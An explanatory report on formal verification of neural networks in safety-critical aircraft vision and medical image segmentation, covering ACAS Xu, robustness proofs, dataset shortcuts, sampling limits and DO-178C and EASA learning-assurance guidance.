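# Formal verification requirements for machine learning in aircraft vision and medical image analysis

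## What does it mean to prove that a learned component is safe?

Formal verification of machine learning uses mathematical proof to establish how a learned component will behave. Learned components are parts of a larger system that get their behaviour from data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Nearly all of them are neural networks. Proof is most needed in safety-critical systems. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines these as systems whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, or badly damage equipment or the environment.

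A runway detector and a network that outlines lesions are two examples of learned components. The runway detector takes a picture from an aircraft's camera during the approach and returns the runway's position in it, for instance as the pixel coordinates of the four corners. Other software can use this position to work out where the aircraft is. The lesion network performs segmentation, which means it labels every voxel (three-dimensional pixel) of a medical scan as lesion or healthy tissue. A doctor may use the outline to measure the lesion or plan treatment. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) lists image-based taxiing, take-off and landing among the aviation functions that machine learning makes possible, because such tasks are difficult or even impossible to program explicitly.

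Each component needs to work only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions its makers intend it for. For the runway detector, these might be daylight, a minimum visibility and a maximum distance from the threshold; for the lesion network, certain scanner types and adult patients. An ideal proof would cover every image that can arise within the domain. Nobody can yet define that set of images precisely, which causes much of the difficulty in verification.

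### What training leaves behind

Once training has ended, a neural network is a fixed arithmetic function. It consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values in the previous layer by stored numbers, the weights, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear step. A very common choice for that step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. If $V_i$ stands for the values in layer $i$, $W_i$ for its weights and $B_i$ for its biases, then each hidden layer computes

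$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i).$$

A network of this kind has no loops and no memory, and the same input always gives the same output. A toy version with one input $x$ and two hidden nodes might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which is the absolute value of $x$. An image network does the same kind of arithmetic with thousands or millions of weights.

The weights come from training. In supervised learning, engineers collect examples labeled with the desired output (photographs with the runway marked, scans on which a radiologist has drawn the lesion), and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step, solely to reduce the gap between the network's outputs and the desired ones. Tambon and colleagues describe this as a move from deduction, where programmers write the rules, to induction, where the rules come from the data. An auditor who opens the finished file finds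 weights, and no group of them corresponds to a requirement. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) points out that most deep learning applications have no formal requirement in the first place.

Developers usually judge a trained network on a held-out test set, which is made up of examples kept back from training. Good performance there is evidence that the network can handle images it did not train on. But the test set is finite and usually comes from the same source as the training data.

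### Specifications, tests and proofs

To prove something about a network, someone first has to state what. A specification is a pair: a set of inputs $X$ and a condition $\varphi$ on the outputs. The network $f$ meets it if

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\ \varphi(f(x)) \text{ holds.}$$

Suppose the specification for the toy network is that for every $x$ between −1 and 1, the output is at most 0.9. Tests at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 all pass, but the specification is false because $x = 0.95$ gives an output of 0.95. An input in the stated set that violates the condition is called a counterexample. If the limit is raised to 1, the specification is true, and the proof is short. When $x$ is zero or more, the first node passes it on and the second gives zero, so the output is $x$. When $x$ is negative, the output is $-x$, and in both cases the output cannot exceed 1. Individual tests alone could not prove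 this, because there are infinitely many numbers between −1 and 1.

Formal verification uses software to do this kind of reasoning for networks far too large to reason about by hand. Aerospace engineers already rely on it for hand-written code. Urban and Miné describe a tool, Astrée, that proves C programs of a few million lines free of run-time errors. For learned components, the usual evidence is still testing. *DeepSafe* (2017) notes that engineers train and test a network on finite sets and then expect it to generalise, but in a safety-critical system they may want a property to hold for every possible input. Testing gives at best a statistical bound on failures. Girard-Satabin and colleagues give the example of a fatal crash of a partly self-driving car whose camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a combination that a tester would have had to think of in advance.

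A verifier, the program that does the proving, typically searches for a counterexample. It either finds one, shows that none exists, or stops with "unknown" or a timeout. A verifier is sound if it never calls a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. A safety argument requires soundness, but tool builders often give up completeness for speed. For example, a fast method might bound each hidden node of the toy network separately. For $x$ between −1 and 1, each node lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show that the output stays at or below 1, because the method ignores that the two nodes are never positive together. It therefore returns "unknown", even though the property holds.

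For software in general, some such compromise is unavoidable. As Urban and Miné note, Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. Complete verifiers do exist for ReLU networks, because these are finite and have no loops, but they can be very slow. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying these networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and a naive solver may have to try every combination. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) puts the worst case at $2^n$ sub-problems for $n$ ReLUs, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs.

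Software that implements a sound method can also be unsound. Katz and colleagues proved their algorithm sound and complete for exact real numbers, but their implementation used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and they said it did not guarantee soundness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that awarded 10 points for a right answer and none for "unknown", and deducted 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the thirteen tools still gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer and 3,164 solved instances. An unfinished tool named Agate had 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The best tools have a low error rate, but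 a "proved" result still comes from a program that may contain bugs. The organisers' longer-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs along with their answers.

### ACAS Xu, the easy case

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It is part of ACAS X, a family that engineers have been developing and that is newer than TCAS, the system large commercial aircraft must carry. Developers first built ACAS Xu as a lookup table from sensor measurements to advisories, but the table needed more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified avionics hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together they need less than 3 megabytes.

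Each network takes five numbers: the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle $\theta$ to the intruder measured from the aircraft's own heading, the angle $\psi$ between the two headings, and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks applies. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

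Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faults in a continuous function. They wrote ten properties instead. The third reads, in words: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" is not the best-scoring advisory. In symbols, with feet, radians and feet per second as units and $y$ for the scores:

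$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

$$\Longrightarrow\quad y_{\text{clear}} > \min(y_{\text{weak left}},\ y_{\text{weak right}},\ y_{\text{strong left}},\ y_{\text{strong right}}).$$

The first line is the input set, which describes an intruder roughly 460 to 550 metres away, within about 3.5 degrees of the nose and on a nearly opposite heading. The second line is the output condition. The researchers proved the property for all 42 networks on which they tried it.

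The verifier did not prove every property. The eighth concerns a large vertical separation after a "weak left" advisory, and the verifier found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The verifier timed out on the seventh property. The second states that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, and it failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers judged these networks to be fine because their strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory can raise the score for "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample therefore establishes only that the network and the specification disagree, and a person still has to work out which is wrong.

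Speed is no longer much of an obstacle for networks of this size. In 2017, checking the first property alone took about four and a half days of computation for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The results were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

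Even a complete set of proofs about the advisories would not show that aircraft following them avoid collisions. That also depends on how the aircraft fly, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

### From five numbers to an image

Safety properties are easy to specify for ACAS Xu because every input has a physical meaning. For example, "directly ahead" translates into a range of $\theta$. Girard-Satabin and colleagues add that the networks receive the intruder's position as an input, so the problem of perception does not arise.

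When the input is a camera image instead of the five numbers, "directly ahead" can no longer be written as a range of input values. VGGNet-16, an image classifier in the 2026 competition, has 150,528 inputs, one for each colour value of each pixel, and no pixel has a meaning of its own. The same pixel may show tarmac in one frame and cloud in the next.

Ideally, the specification would say that for every image that shows a runway, the output marks that runway. But nobody knows how to define "images that show a runway" as a condition on pixel values. Girard-Satabin and colleagues observe that any grid of numbers between 0 and 255 is technically an image. Few such grids make sense, and we cannot describe which ones do. The output condition has the same problem. Checking that the four corners are right requires knowing where the runway is, and a formula that could determine this from the pixels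 without error would already be a perfect runway detector. For lesions, a radiologist provides the reference outline one scan at a time.

Most researchers therefore prove something weaker, which needs no definition of a runway or a lesion. A network is locally robust at an example $x_0$, within distance $\varepsilon$, if

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\quad \mathrm{class}(f(x')) = \mathrm{class}(f(x_0)).$$

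The expression $\|x' - x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input value. On an image with 256 brightness levels, $\varepsilon = 2/255$ allows every colour value to change by up to two levels in either direction, independently of the others. When the output is a position rather than a class, as with runway corners, the condition is that the output moves by no more than a stated amount. For a segmentation, the condition can be that each voxel keeps its class.

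Local robustness means that a network's answer is stable around one example, not that the answer is correct. If the lesion network misses the tumour in $x_0$, a proof of local robustness guarantees that it also misses the tumour in every neighbouring scan. A network that answers "healthy" for every voxel of every scan is locally robust everywhere. The proof does not normally cover the next patient's scan, which will usually lie far outside the neighbourhood. The size of the neighbourhood that can be proved robust also varies between examples. On one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues found a counterexample within 0.05 of one input, while another input was robust up to 0.1. They concluded that acceptable thresholds have to be set separately for each input.

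A global version of this property would require the same stability around every input at once. Girard-Satabin and colleagues call checking it intractable, and Katz and colleagues managed to check a variant of it only for small networks. A classifier also cannot satisfy it, at least over the full range of pixel values, because two inputs on either side of a boundary between classes can be arbitrarily close together.

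In practice, researchers assess local robustness on the held-out test set. For each test image, they check that the network's label is correct and then try to prove that it stays the same throughout the image's neighbourhood. The share of images that pass both steps is the certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for a network trained specifically to make such proofs easier. It labelled 83.54% of the test images correctly. With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, its certified accuracy was 66.04%, and the verifier reached no result within 1,000 seconds for 6.58% of the images. Each successful proof covers every variation within the neighbourhood of one photograph. Extending the results to the rest of the operational design domain still requires statistical inference, which depends on how well the test set matches the domain.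 A runway detector whose held-out photographs all show clear weather could have high accuracy and high certified accuracy and still fail in rain.

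## Why does proof matter more when no one can program the function or the data may be biased?

Proof matters more when no one can program the function because engineers then have only the network and their data to rely on. If they could write the function by hand, they could install it instead of the network, keep it as a fallback for inputs where the network goes wrong, or use it as a reference that gives the right answer for any input. Proof also matters more when the data may be biased. A held-out test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it shares any dataset bias, meaning a systematic difference between the collected examples and the cases that come up in use. A requirement written without looking at the data does not inherit that bias.

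### Four functions with less and less to fall back on

All three options remain open for collision avoidance. Engineers computed the ACAS Xu lookup tables from an explicit model of how encounters unfold, and it may be possible to shrink them without a neural network. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) rewrote the five tables, each covering nearly 90 million encounter states, as decision diagrams. Each diagram finds the advisory by answering a series of yes/no questions about the input's binary digits, and stores identical branches only once. Because neighbouring states usually share an advisory, each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8, with no change to any advisory. The diagrams omit the scores behind the advisories, which the system needs when several intruders are nearby.

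The networks take up even less space, about 0.5 megabytes per table, but they are not exact. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched the table 92 to 99% of the time in states where it gives "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70% of the time where it gives a turn. The researchers picked the five arbitrarily, so other networks may do better or worse.

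A table can also correct a network's mistakes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) used two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal advisories and one for vertical. They ran the networks on every grid point of the tables, about 2 million points for the first system and 36 million for the second, and stored the correct advisory wherever a network got it wrong. In operation, the software checks these stored exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no match. The networks were right on 99.65% and 97.77% of points on average. A less accurate network would need more stored exceptions, but the combined system would be just as correct.

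Running every input in a finite set amounts to a proof. This proof holds only at the grid points, and the software rounds each measured state to the nearest point before producing an output. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) applies the same rounding to ACAS Xu, so the network receives only inputs from the grid. Christensen and colleagues also warn that their systems are much smaller than the real ones. The horizontal system, for instance, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second.

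When a network and a requirement disagree, checking the requirement against the tables helps to settle which is at fault. Boniol and colleagues found that the table satisfies the eighth of Katz and colleagues' properties, which a network had violated, so the network is at fault there. But four of the other properties fail on at least one of the tables, including some that the earlier work had proved on networks. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the higher-level requirements should count as the truth.

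The second function, braking distance, keeps the reference and loses most of the rest. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, describes work at Airbus on networks that predict how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. A physics model that the authorities have validated already calculates this, but it needs too much memory and computing time to run on board. Engineers can still query it on the ground for any input they like. The safety requirement is also easy to state, because only underestimates are dangerous. If $f$ is the physics model and $g$ the network, then

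$$g(x) \ge f(x)\quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the domain.}$$

A network with ordinary training, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, broke this requirement on 55% of test cases. Training that penalises them differently only reduced this to 53%. One remedy is to add a constant to every prediction, just large enough to remove all underestimates on a separate calibration set. In *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta showed that with 181,000 calibration samples, the chance of an underestimate on a new input was at most 4 in 10,000. This coverage guarantee applies only to new inputs drawn from the same distribution, so it is weaker than a proof for all inputs. Adding the constant also made the predictions much less accurate, raising the mean squared error from about 5 to between 94 and 142, depending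 on the training method.

Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, obtained a proof for the whole domain by assuming that $f$ never decreases when an input increases. More speed, for example, never means a shorter braking distance. They cover the domain with boxes, each running from a lowest corner $a$ to a highest corner $b$, and train $g$ until $g(a) \ge f(b)$ for every box. They also restrict $g$ to non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions, so that it never decreases either. Then, for any $x$ in a box,

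$$g(x) \ge g(a) \ge f(b) \ge f(x).$$

Requiring a proof reduces accuracy here too. On an industrial dataset, Ducoffe reports a root-mean-square error of 445.7 for this method and 3.3 for an ordinary network with no guarantee. The method cannot work on images because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and a runway's position does not move steadily in one direction as a pixel gets brighter.

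Nobody has a model to query for runway detection, but geometry provides a partial reference. If engineers know the runway's position and the aircraft's position and tilt, they can calculate where the runway's corners should appear in the picture. *PhD lightning talk* (Cohen, 2023), which introduces a doctoral project with Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA on verifying vision-based landing, lists these quantities: longitude, latitude and altitude for both runway and aircraft, plus the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. The calculation gives the right answer for individual photographs from logged flights or simulators. It does not provide a rule for locating the corners from pixels, and in flight the aircraft's position is what the system is meant to determine.

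Whether a function can be programmed by hand is also a matter of degree. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, simulated a self-driving car that followed its lane with a hand-written line detector and used a network only to judge the distance to traffic cones. A hand-written detector might also find the edges of a runway in clear weather, but it would probably fail in the difficult conditions where engineers most need an independent check.

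Lesion segmentation has the weakest reference of the four, because the right answer is a matter of judgement. Suppose one radiologist draws a round lesion with a radius of 5 millimetres and another includes the blurred rim and draws it at 6. The second outline encloses 73% more volume. A common measure of agreement, the Dice score, divides twice the volume of the overlap by the sum of the two volumes, so that 1 means identical outlines. A network that reproduced the first radiologist's outline perfectly would score 0.73 against the second, and no formula can determine which outline is correct.

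| Function | Non-learned replacement | Fallback in operation | Reference for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advisories | The tables, in compressed form | Table entries where the network is wrong | The tables, at every grid point |
| Braking distance | None that fits on board | A coarse table of safe overestimates, if memory allows | The physics model, at any input |
| Runway detection | None for the whole operational design domain | Other instruments or the pilot | Geometry, for single images with a known camera position |
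| Lesion segmentation | None | A doctor who draws the outline by hand | Annotators, who may disagree |

### A shortcut that survives testing

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that the data encode the requirements engineers want the network to meet. If the data are biased, so are the requirements, and a test set from the same source checks the network against the same biased requirements.

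Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 scans of patients with a disease and 1,000 of healthy people. One scanner prints a small marker in the corner of its images, and the hospital uses that scanner mostly for patients who are already ill. The marker appears on 950 of the diseased scans and 50 of the healthy ones. It is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no sound connection with the disease. Ordinary training does not prevent a network from using it. In the extreme case, the network uses only the marker, labeling a scan diseased if it has the marker and healthy if it doesn't. It is then right on 950 diseased scans and 950 healthy ones, or 95% of the total. Its accuracy is also 95% on a held-out test set with the same proportions, and a larger test set from the same hospital only makes that estimate more precise.

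A second hospital, which prints the marker on every scan, then installs the network. Of its patients, 10% have the disease. The network classifies every patient as diseased, so for every 1,000 patients it is right about 100 and raises 900 false alarms. Its accuracy has fallen from 95% to 10%. At a third hospital, 10% of patients also have the disease, but no scan has the marker. The network classifies everyone there as healthy, so it is 90% accurate but misses every patient with the disease.

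Someone who had never seen the dataset could still write down that the marker should make no difference:

$$\text{for every scan } x,\quad \mathrm{class}(f(x_{\text{with marker}})) = \mathrm{class}(f(x_{\text{without marker}})).$$

The two versions of each scan differ only in the corner, and the property is that the network gives both the same answer. This property requires no definition of the disease and no labels. When the verifier tries to prove it for the network that reads the marker, the proof fails on the first scan, and the verifier returns the two versions with their different answers as a counterexample.

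An engineer could find this fault without a verifier by pasting the marker onto a few scans and checking whether the answers change. Proof becomes more useful when the dependence is subtler, for example if the network responds to the marker only at certain brightness levels, or only in scans that already look doubtful. A few pasted examples could miss the combinations that matter, whereas a proof for a given scan can cover every brightness and position of the marker within a stated range. Both methods require someone to suspect the marker first.

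Whether a proof exposes bias depends on the property being proved. Local robustness would not expose the marker-reading network. If the marker is white on a black background, changing each pixel by two brightness levels neither creates nor removes it. The network would be provably robust around every scan in the test set, and its certified accuracy would be 95%. The bias would go undetected because the neighbourhoods surround scans from the biased dataset and are too small to include a change of marker.

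Researchers have proved properties like the marker one for networks that classify tables of personal data, where the suspect feature is a separate input. Urban and colleagues built a tool called Libra that checks whether a network's classification ever depends on inputs the user has named as sensitive to bias. According to Urban and Miné, Libra might need a few days to cover the full input space of a network with 20 hidden nodes, but only about three hours to cover a fraction of the input space of one with 1,280. The running time therefore depends heavily on how much of the input space the property covers. In a scan, the marker is a patch of pixels rather than a single entry, so the property needs a description of what the patch can look like.

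A check can also be independent of the training data if the people doing it don't know which data was used. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a Boeing network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. Boeing gave the network to a team in Berkeley without telling them which images it had used for training, so the team did not know in advance where the data might have gaps.

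### How much can trials without a failure establish?

Even an unbiased test set runs into a limit of sample size. Suppose a component fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the one that gives the run a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

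After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To support a claim of one failure in ten million, a developer needs about thirty million trials without a failure. *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Claviere, 2020) gives a stricter example from aviation, where a catastrophic failure must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing this would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

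The trials also have to be independent and representative. At 30 frames per second, a camera records thirty million images in under 12 days, but consecutive frames from one approach are nearly identical, so together they count as little more than one trial. Representative trials are even harder to get. In the marker example, thirty million scans from the first hospital would have provided no evidence about the other two.

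With a reference model and a computer, engineers can at least generate trials with little effort. For 181,000 trials without a failure, the simple rule gives a bound of about 1.7 in 100,000. The Airbus bound of 4 in 10,000 is looser partly because it allows only a one-in-a-billion risk of being wrong, compared with 5% for the simple rule, and partly because it must hold for a constant that the engineers choose after seeing the data. For runways and lesions, somebody has to collect an image and check its label for each trial. A proof avoids the sampling limit because it rules out every failure in its input set, however rare, but it doesn't show how often real inputs fall inside that set.

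### Objections

The functions with no hand-written version are also the hardest to specify. Dreossi and colleagues call writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The networks also tend to be larger. Ducoffe gives about 50,000 parameters for braking-distance networks and roughly 2 to 6 million for computer vision networks. So proof is hardest to obtain for the functions that, by the first part of the argument, need it most. Still, a requirement can be useful without being complete. The marker property excludes one specific fault without defining the disease, and there are several ways to write similar properties for images. But such properties do not replace the missing reference, because a network could satisfy all of them and still overlook a tumour. It is reasonable to require proofs of named properties in addition to testing, but nobody can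 yet prove that a lesion network is correct.

Dreossi and colleagues instead wrote a requirement for the whole vehicle, which had to keep a minimum distance from the cones. Their software then varied the scene in simulation, including the colour of a broken-down car behind the cones. When that car was orange, the network missed the cones, and the vehicle changed lanes too late and crashed. The requirement came from outside the training data, as the marker property does. However, the software only searched for failures, so finding none would not have proved that none existed.

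Better data may well achieve more than proof for the same money. In the marker example, a developer could crop the corner off every scan or collect scans from hospitals that use markers differently, and neither requires a verifier. Scans from other hospitals can also reveal shortcuts nobody had thought of, which a proof of a listed property cannot do. Proof helps after the developer has retrained the network and wants to know whether it now ignores the marker or merely relies on it less. Developers can also add counterexamples from verification to the training set, as Dreossi and colleagues did with the failures their search found.

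A more serious worry is that a narrow proof creates false confidence. ACAS Xu is the clearest case. Earlier proofs covered only single advisories. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined what happens when an aircraft follows the advisories over time, and found encounters that end in a collision.

For camera images, researchers often have to simplify the problem before they can prove anything. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes how an earlier team made a taxiing system simple enough to verify. The team reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16, which cut the input values from 216,000 to 128, and used a small network to generate the images in place of a camera. Recent work still replaces the camera with learned models. *Stochastic World Models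 for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses them to render frames for taxiing and emergency braking. A reader told only that the system has been "verified" will assume the proof covers far more than it does. It would help if every such claim stated its input set and simplifications, although a regulator or hospital buyer would still need the expertise to judge how much those leave out.

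Finally, a person may remain in charge. A radiologist who does the whole task again provides the fallback that nobody could program, which makes proof much less necessary. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the network's outlines can catch a missed lesion as well as ever, but one who only corrects those outlines may miss it too, because there is no outline to correct. Pilots also have little time. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft covers the last kilometre before the runway in about 14 seconds, and within that time the pilot has to notice that the computed position is wrong and take over. Developers can measure how often people catch such errors, for instance by planting known mistakes among the network's outputs, and a regulator could ask for that figure from anyone who offers human review in place of a proof.

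## What do aviation and medical-device regulators require?

As of October 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a formal proof for a learned component in an aircraft or a medical device. Aviation authorities accept proofs as evidence for hand-written software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied how to use them on neural networks, but its rules for machine learning are still proposals. Medical regulators judge a product mainly by its performance on patients' data and leave most engineering methods to the manufacturer.

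### How aviation approves hand-written software

Companies that develop airborne software normally follow DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same standard as ED-12C. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognise DO-178C as one acceptable way to meet their binding safety rules, so a company can use another method if it convinces them that the method works equally well.

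Engineers first assess what could happen if the function failed. The worst outcome determines the software's assurance level, and the level determines how much evidence the developers must produce. For large aeroplanes, the scale looks like this:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | What tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | Every condition within every decision |
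| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | $10^{-7}$ | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | $10^{-5}$ | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No figure to demonstrate | Nothing specified |
| E | No effect on safety | None | Nothing specified |

A small example illustrates the last column. Suppose a program warns the crew if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. One test that triggers the warning exercises every statement. Level B also requires a test in which the warning stays off. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. This takes three tests: low with wheels up gives a warning, low with wheels down does not, and high with wheels up does not.

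The probabilities apply to failures of aircraft systems. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software, because a design error is present from the start and does not develop at random as a crack in a pump does. The standard instead requires careful work, with 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D.

Much of that work is tracing. Engineers break each system requirement down into software requirements, and those into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They then record which code implements which requirement. A reviewer can follow the record forwards to find requirements without code, or backwards to find code that no requirement calls for and that might do something nobody intended. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* that tracing is often difficult in practice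 even for conventional software.

DO-333, a supplement that RTCA published alongside DO-178C, explains how a formal proof can replace some of the reviews and tests. Engineers must state the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify their assumptions and use a sound method. They must still run some tests on the real hardware, because a proof about code does not establish that the processor and sensors behave as assumed. Formal proof is an accepted method for hand-written software, but it is not mandatory at any assurance level.

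### Where tracing breaks

A company could put a neural network through DO-178C by treating its trained weights as part of the requirements. The low-level requirement for each layer would then be to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i)$ with the listed weights. Engineers could trace every line of code to that formula and use DO-333 to prove that the code computes it. This would catch programming errors but would not show that the network finds runways.

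Traceability fails one step earlier, between a requirement such as "return the runway's corners to within five pixels" and the weights. No group of weights implements that requirement, so a reviewer cannot trace from the requirement to the weights or back. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee that is writing an industry standard for machine learning, describes the same problem. Training produces the low-level design, which nobody can trace directly to the function's purpose. The committee had first reviewed existing standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) to find out whether they were compatible with machine learning.

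Code coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. The code that runs a network is mostly loops that multiply and add, and one image executes nearly all of it. Each ReLU involves a decision about whether a value is positive, but all the nodes can share the same few lines of code, so one image will normally produce both outcomes. A team could therefore come close to full Level A coverage by testing only one photograph of a runway in sunshine.

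The FAA has explored an alternative, Overarching Properties, which drops the long list of objectives. According to Tambon and colleagues, the developer has to show that the specified behaviour is what people want, that the implementation follows it under foreseeable conditions, and that anything extra in the implementation has no unacceptable effect on safety. The last condition would cover the marker-reading network of the previous chapter, since reading markers was not part of its intended task. But there is no checklist for deciding when a developer has shown enough, and in 2021 Tambon and colleagues saw little sign of wide adoption.

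### EASA's learning assurance

EASA addresses the broken trace with learning assurance, planned activities that justify confidence in the data and the training as well as in the finished software. It grew out of two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used visual landing guidance as its example. EASA called the resulting report a first major step towards defining learning assurance. The second project ended in 2021 and dealt with a system that detects other aircraft. Its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), carries a disclaimer that nothing in it is binding advice or creates any expectation of approval.

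The process has the shape of a W. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through increasingly broad tests. With a learned component, developers go down and up once to obtain a trained network they trust, and again to put it on the aircraft's computer. For a runway detector, the steps would be:

1. Engineers write the requirements and define the operational design domain, including visibility, distance and types of runway. The ordinary standards for system development cover this step.
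2. They collect, label and process images for training, validation and testing, and check them against those requirements. If the domain includes dusk, the data must too.
3. Before training, they choose the measures of performance, the candidate network designs and the rule for picking a winner.
4. They train the candidates and compare them on the validation images until they have one model.
5. They evaluate that model on the held-out test set, estimate how well it will do on new images and study its failures. The results go into the aircraft's safety assessment.
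6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware, which usually differs from the computers used for training.
7. They check the converted model's speed, memory use and accuracy, and integrate it with the rest of the system.
8. An independent check goes back over the data and the training, to confirm that the team used the data correctly and that it represents the domain.
9. Engineers verify the complete system against its original requirements.

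Cima and colleagues warn that if a team evaluates many models on the test set in step 5 and keeps the best, it has partly fitted its choice to those images, which can invalidate the estimate of future performance.

A formal proof could contribute at step 5, on the trained network, or at step 7, on the converted one. The difference matters because the conversion may round the weights or rearrange the arithmetic. Suppose a verifier has proved that one corner coordinate from the trained network $f$ moves by at most $\delta$ for every image $x'$ near an example $x_0$. If the converted network $g$ never differs from $f$ by more than $\eta$ in that neighbourhood, then

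$$|g(x') - g(x_0)| \le |g(x') - f(x')| + |f(x') - f(x_0)| + |f(x_0) - g(x_0)| \le \delta + 2\eta.$$

With a proved limit of 3 pixels and a conversion error of at most 0.5, the coordinate on the aircraft can move by up to 4 pixels. But the engineers need a bound on $\eta$ that holds for every image in the neighbourhood, and comparing the two networks on test images does not provide one. They can avoid the problem by verifying the converted network directly, if a verifier can handle its arithmetic.

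### From concept papers to a proposed rule

EASA turned these ideas into a series of concept papers. *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, which followed a public consultation in 2021, was meant to give companies an early view of what the agency might expect. "Level 1" refers to the relationship between the system and the people using it, and is unrelated to the assurance levels of DO-178C. EASA (2026) describes Level 1 as assistance to a person, Level 2 as cooperation in which the system acts under human oversight, and Level 3 as advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. A runway detector that shows a pilot its estimate would be Level 1. If it fed an autopilot that the pilot supervised, it would probably be Level 2.

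EASA extended the guidance to Level 2 in Issue 2, published in March 2024. In June 2026 it published a proposed Issue 3, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. These papers are guidance and create no legal duties.

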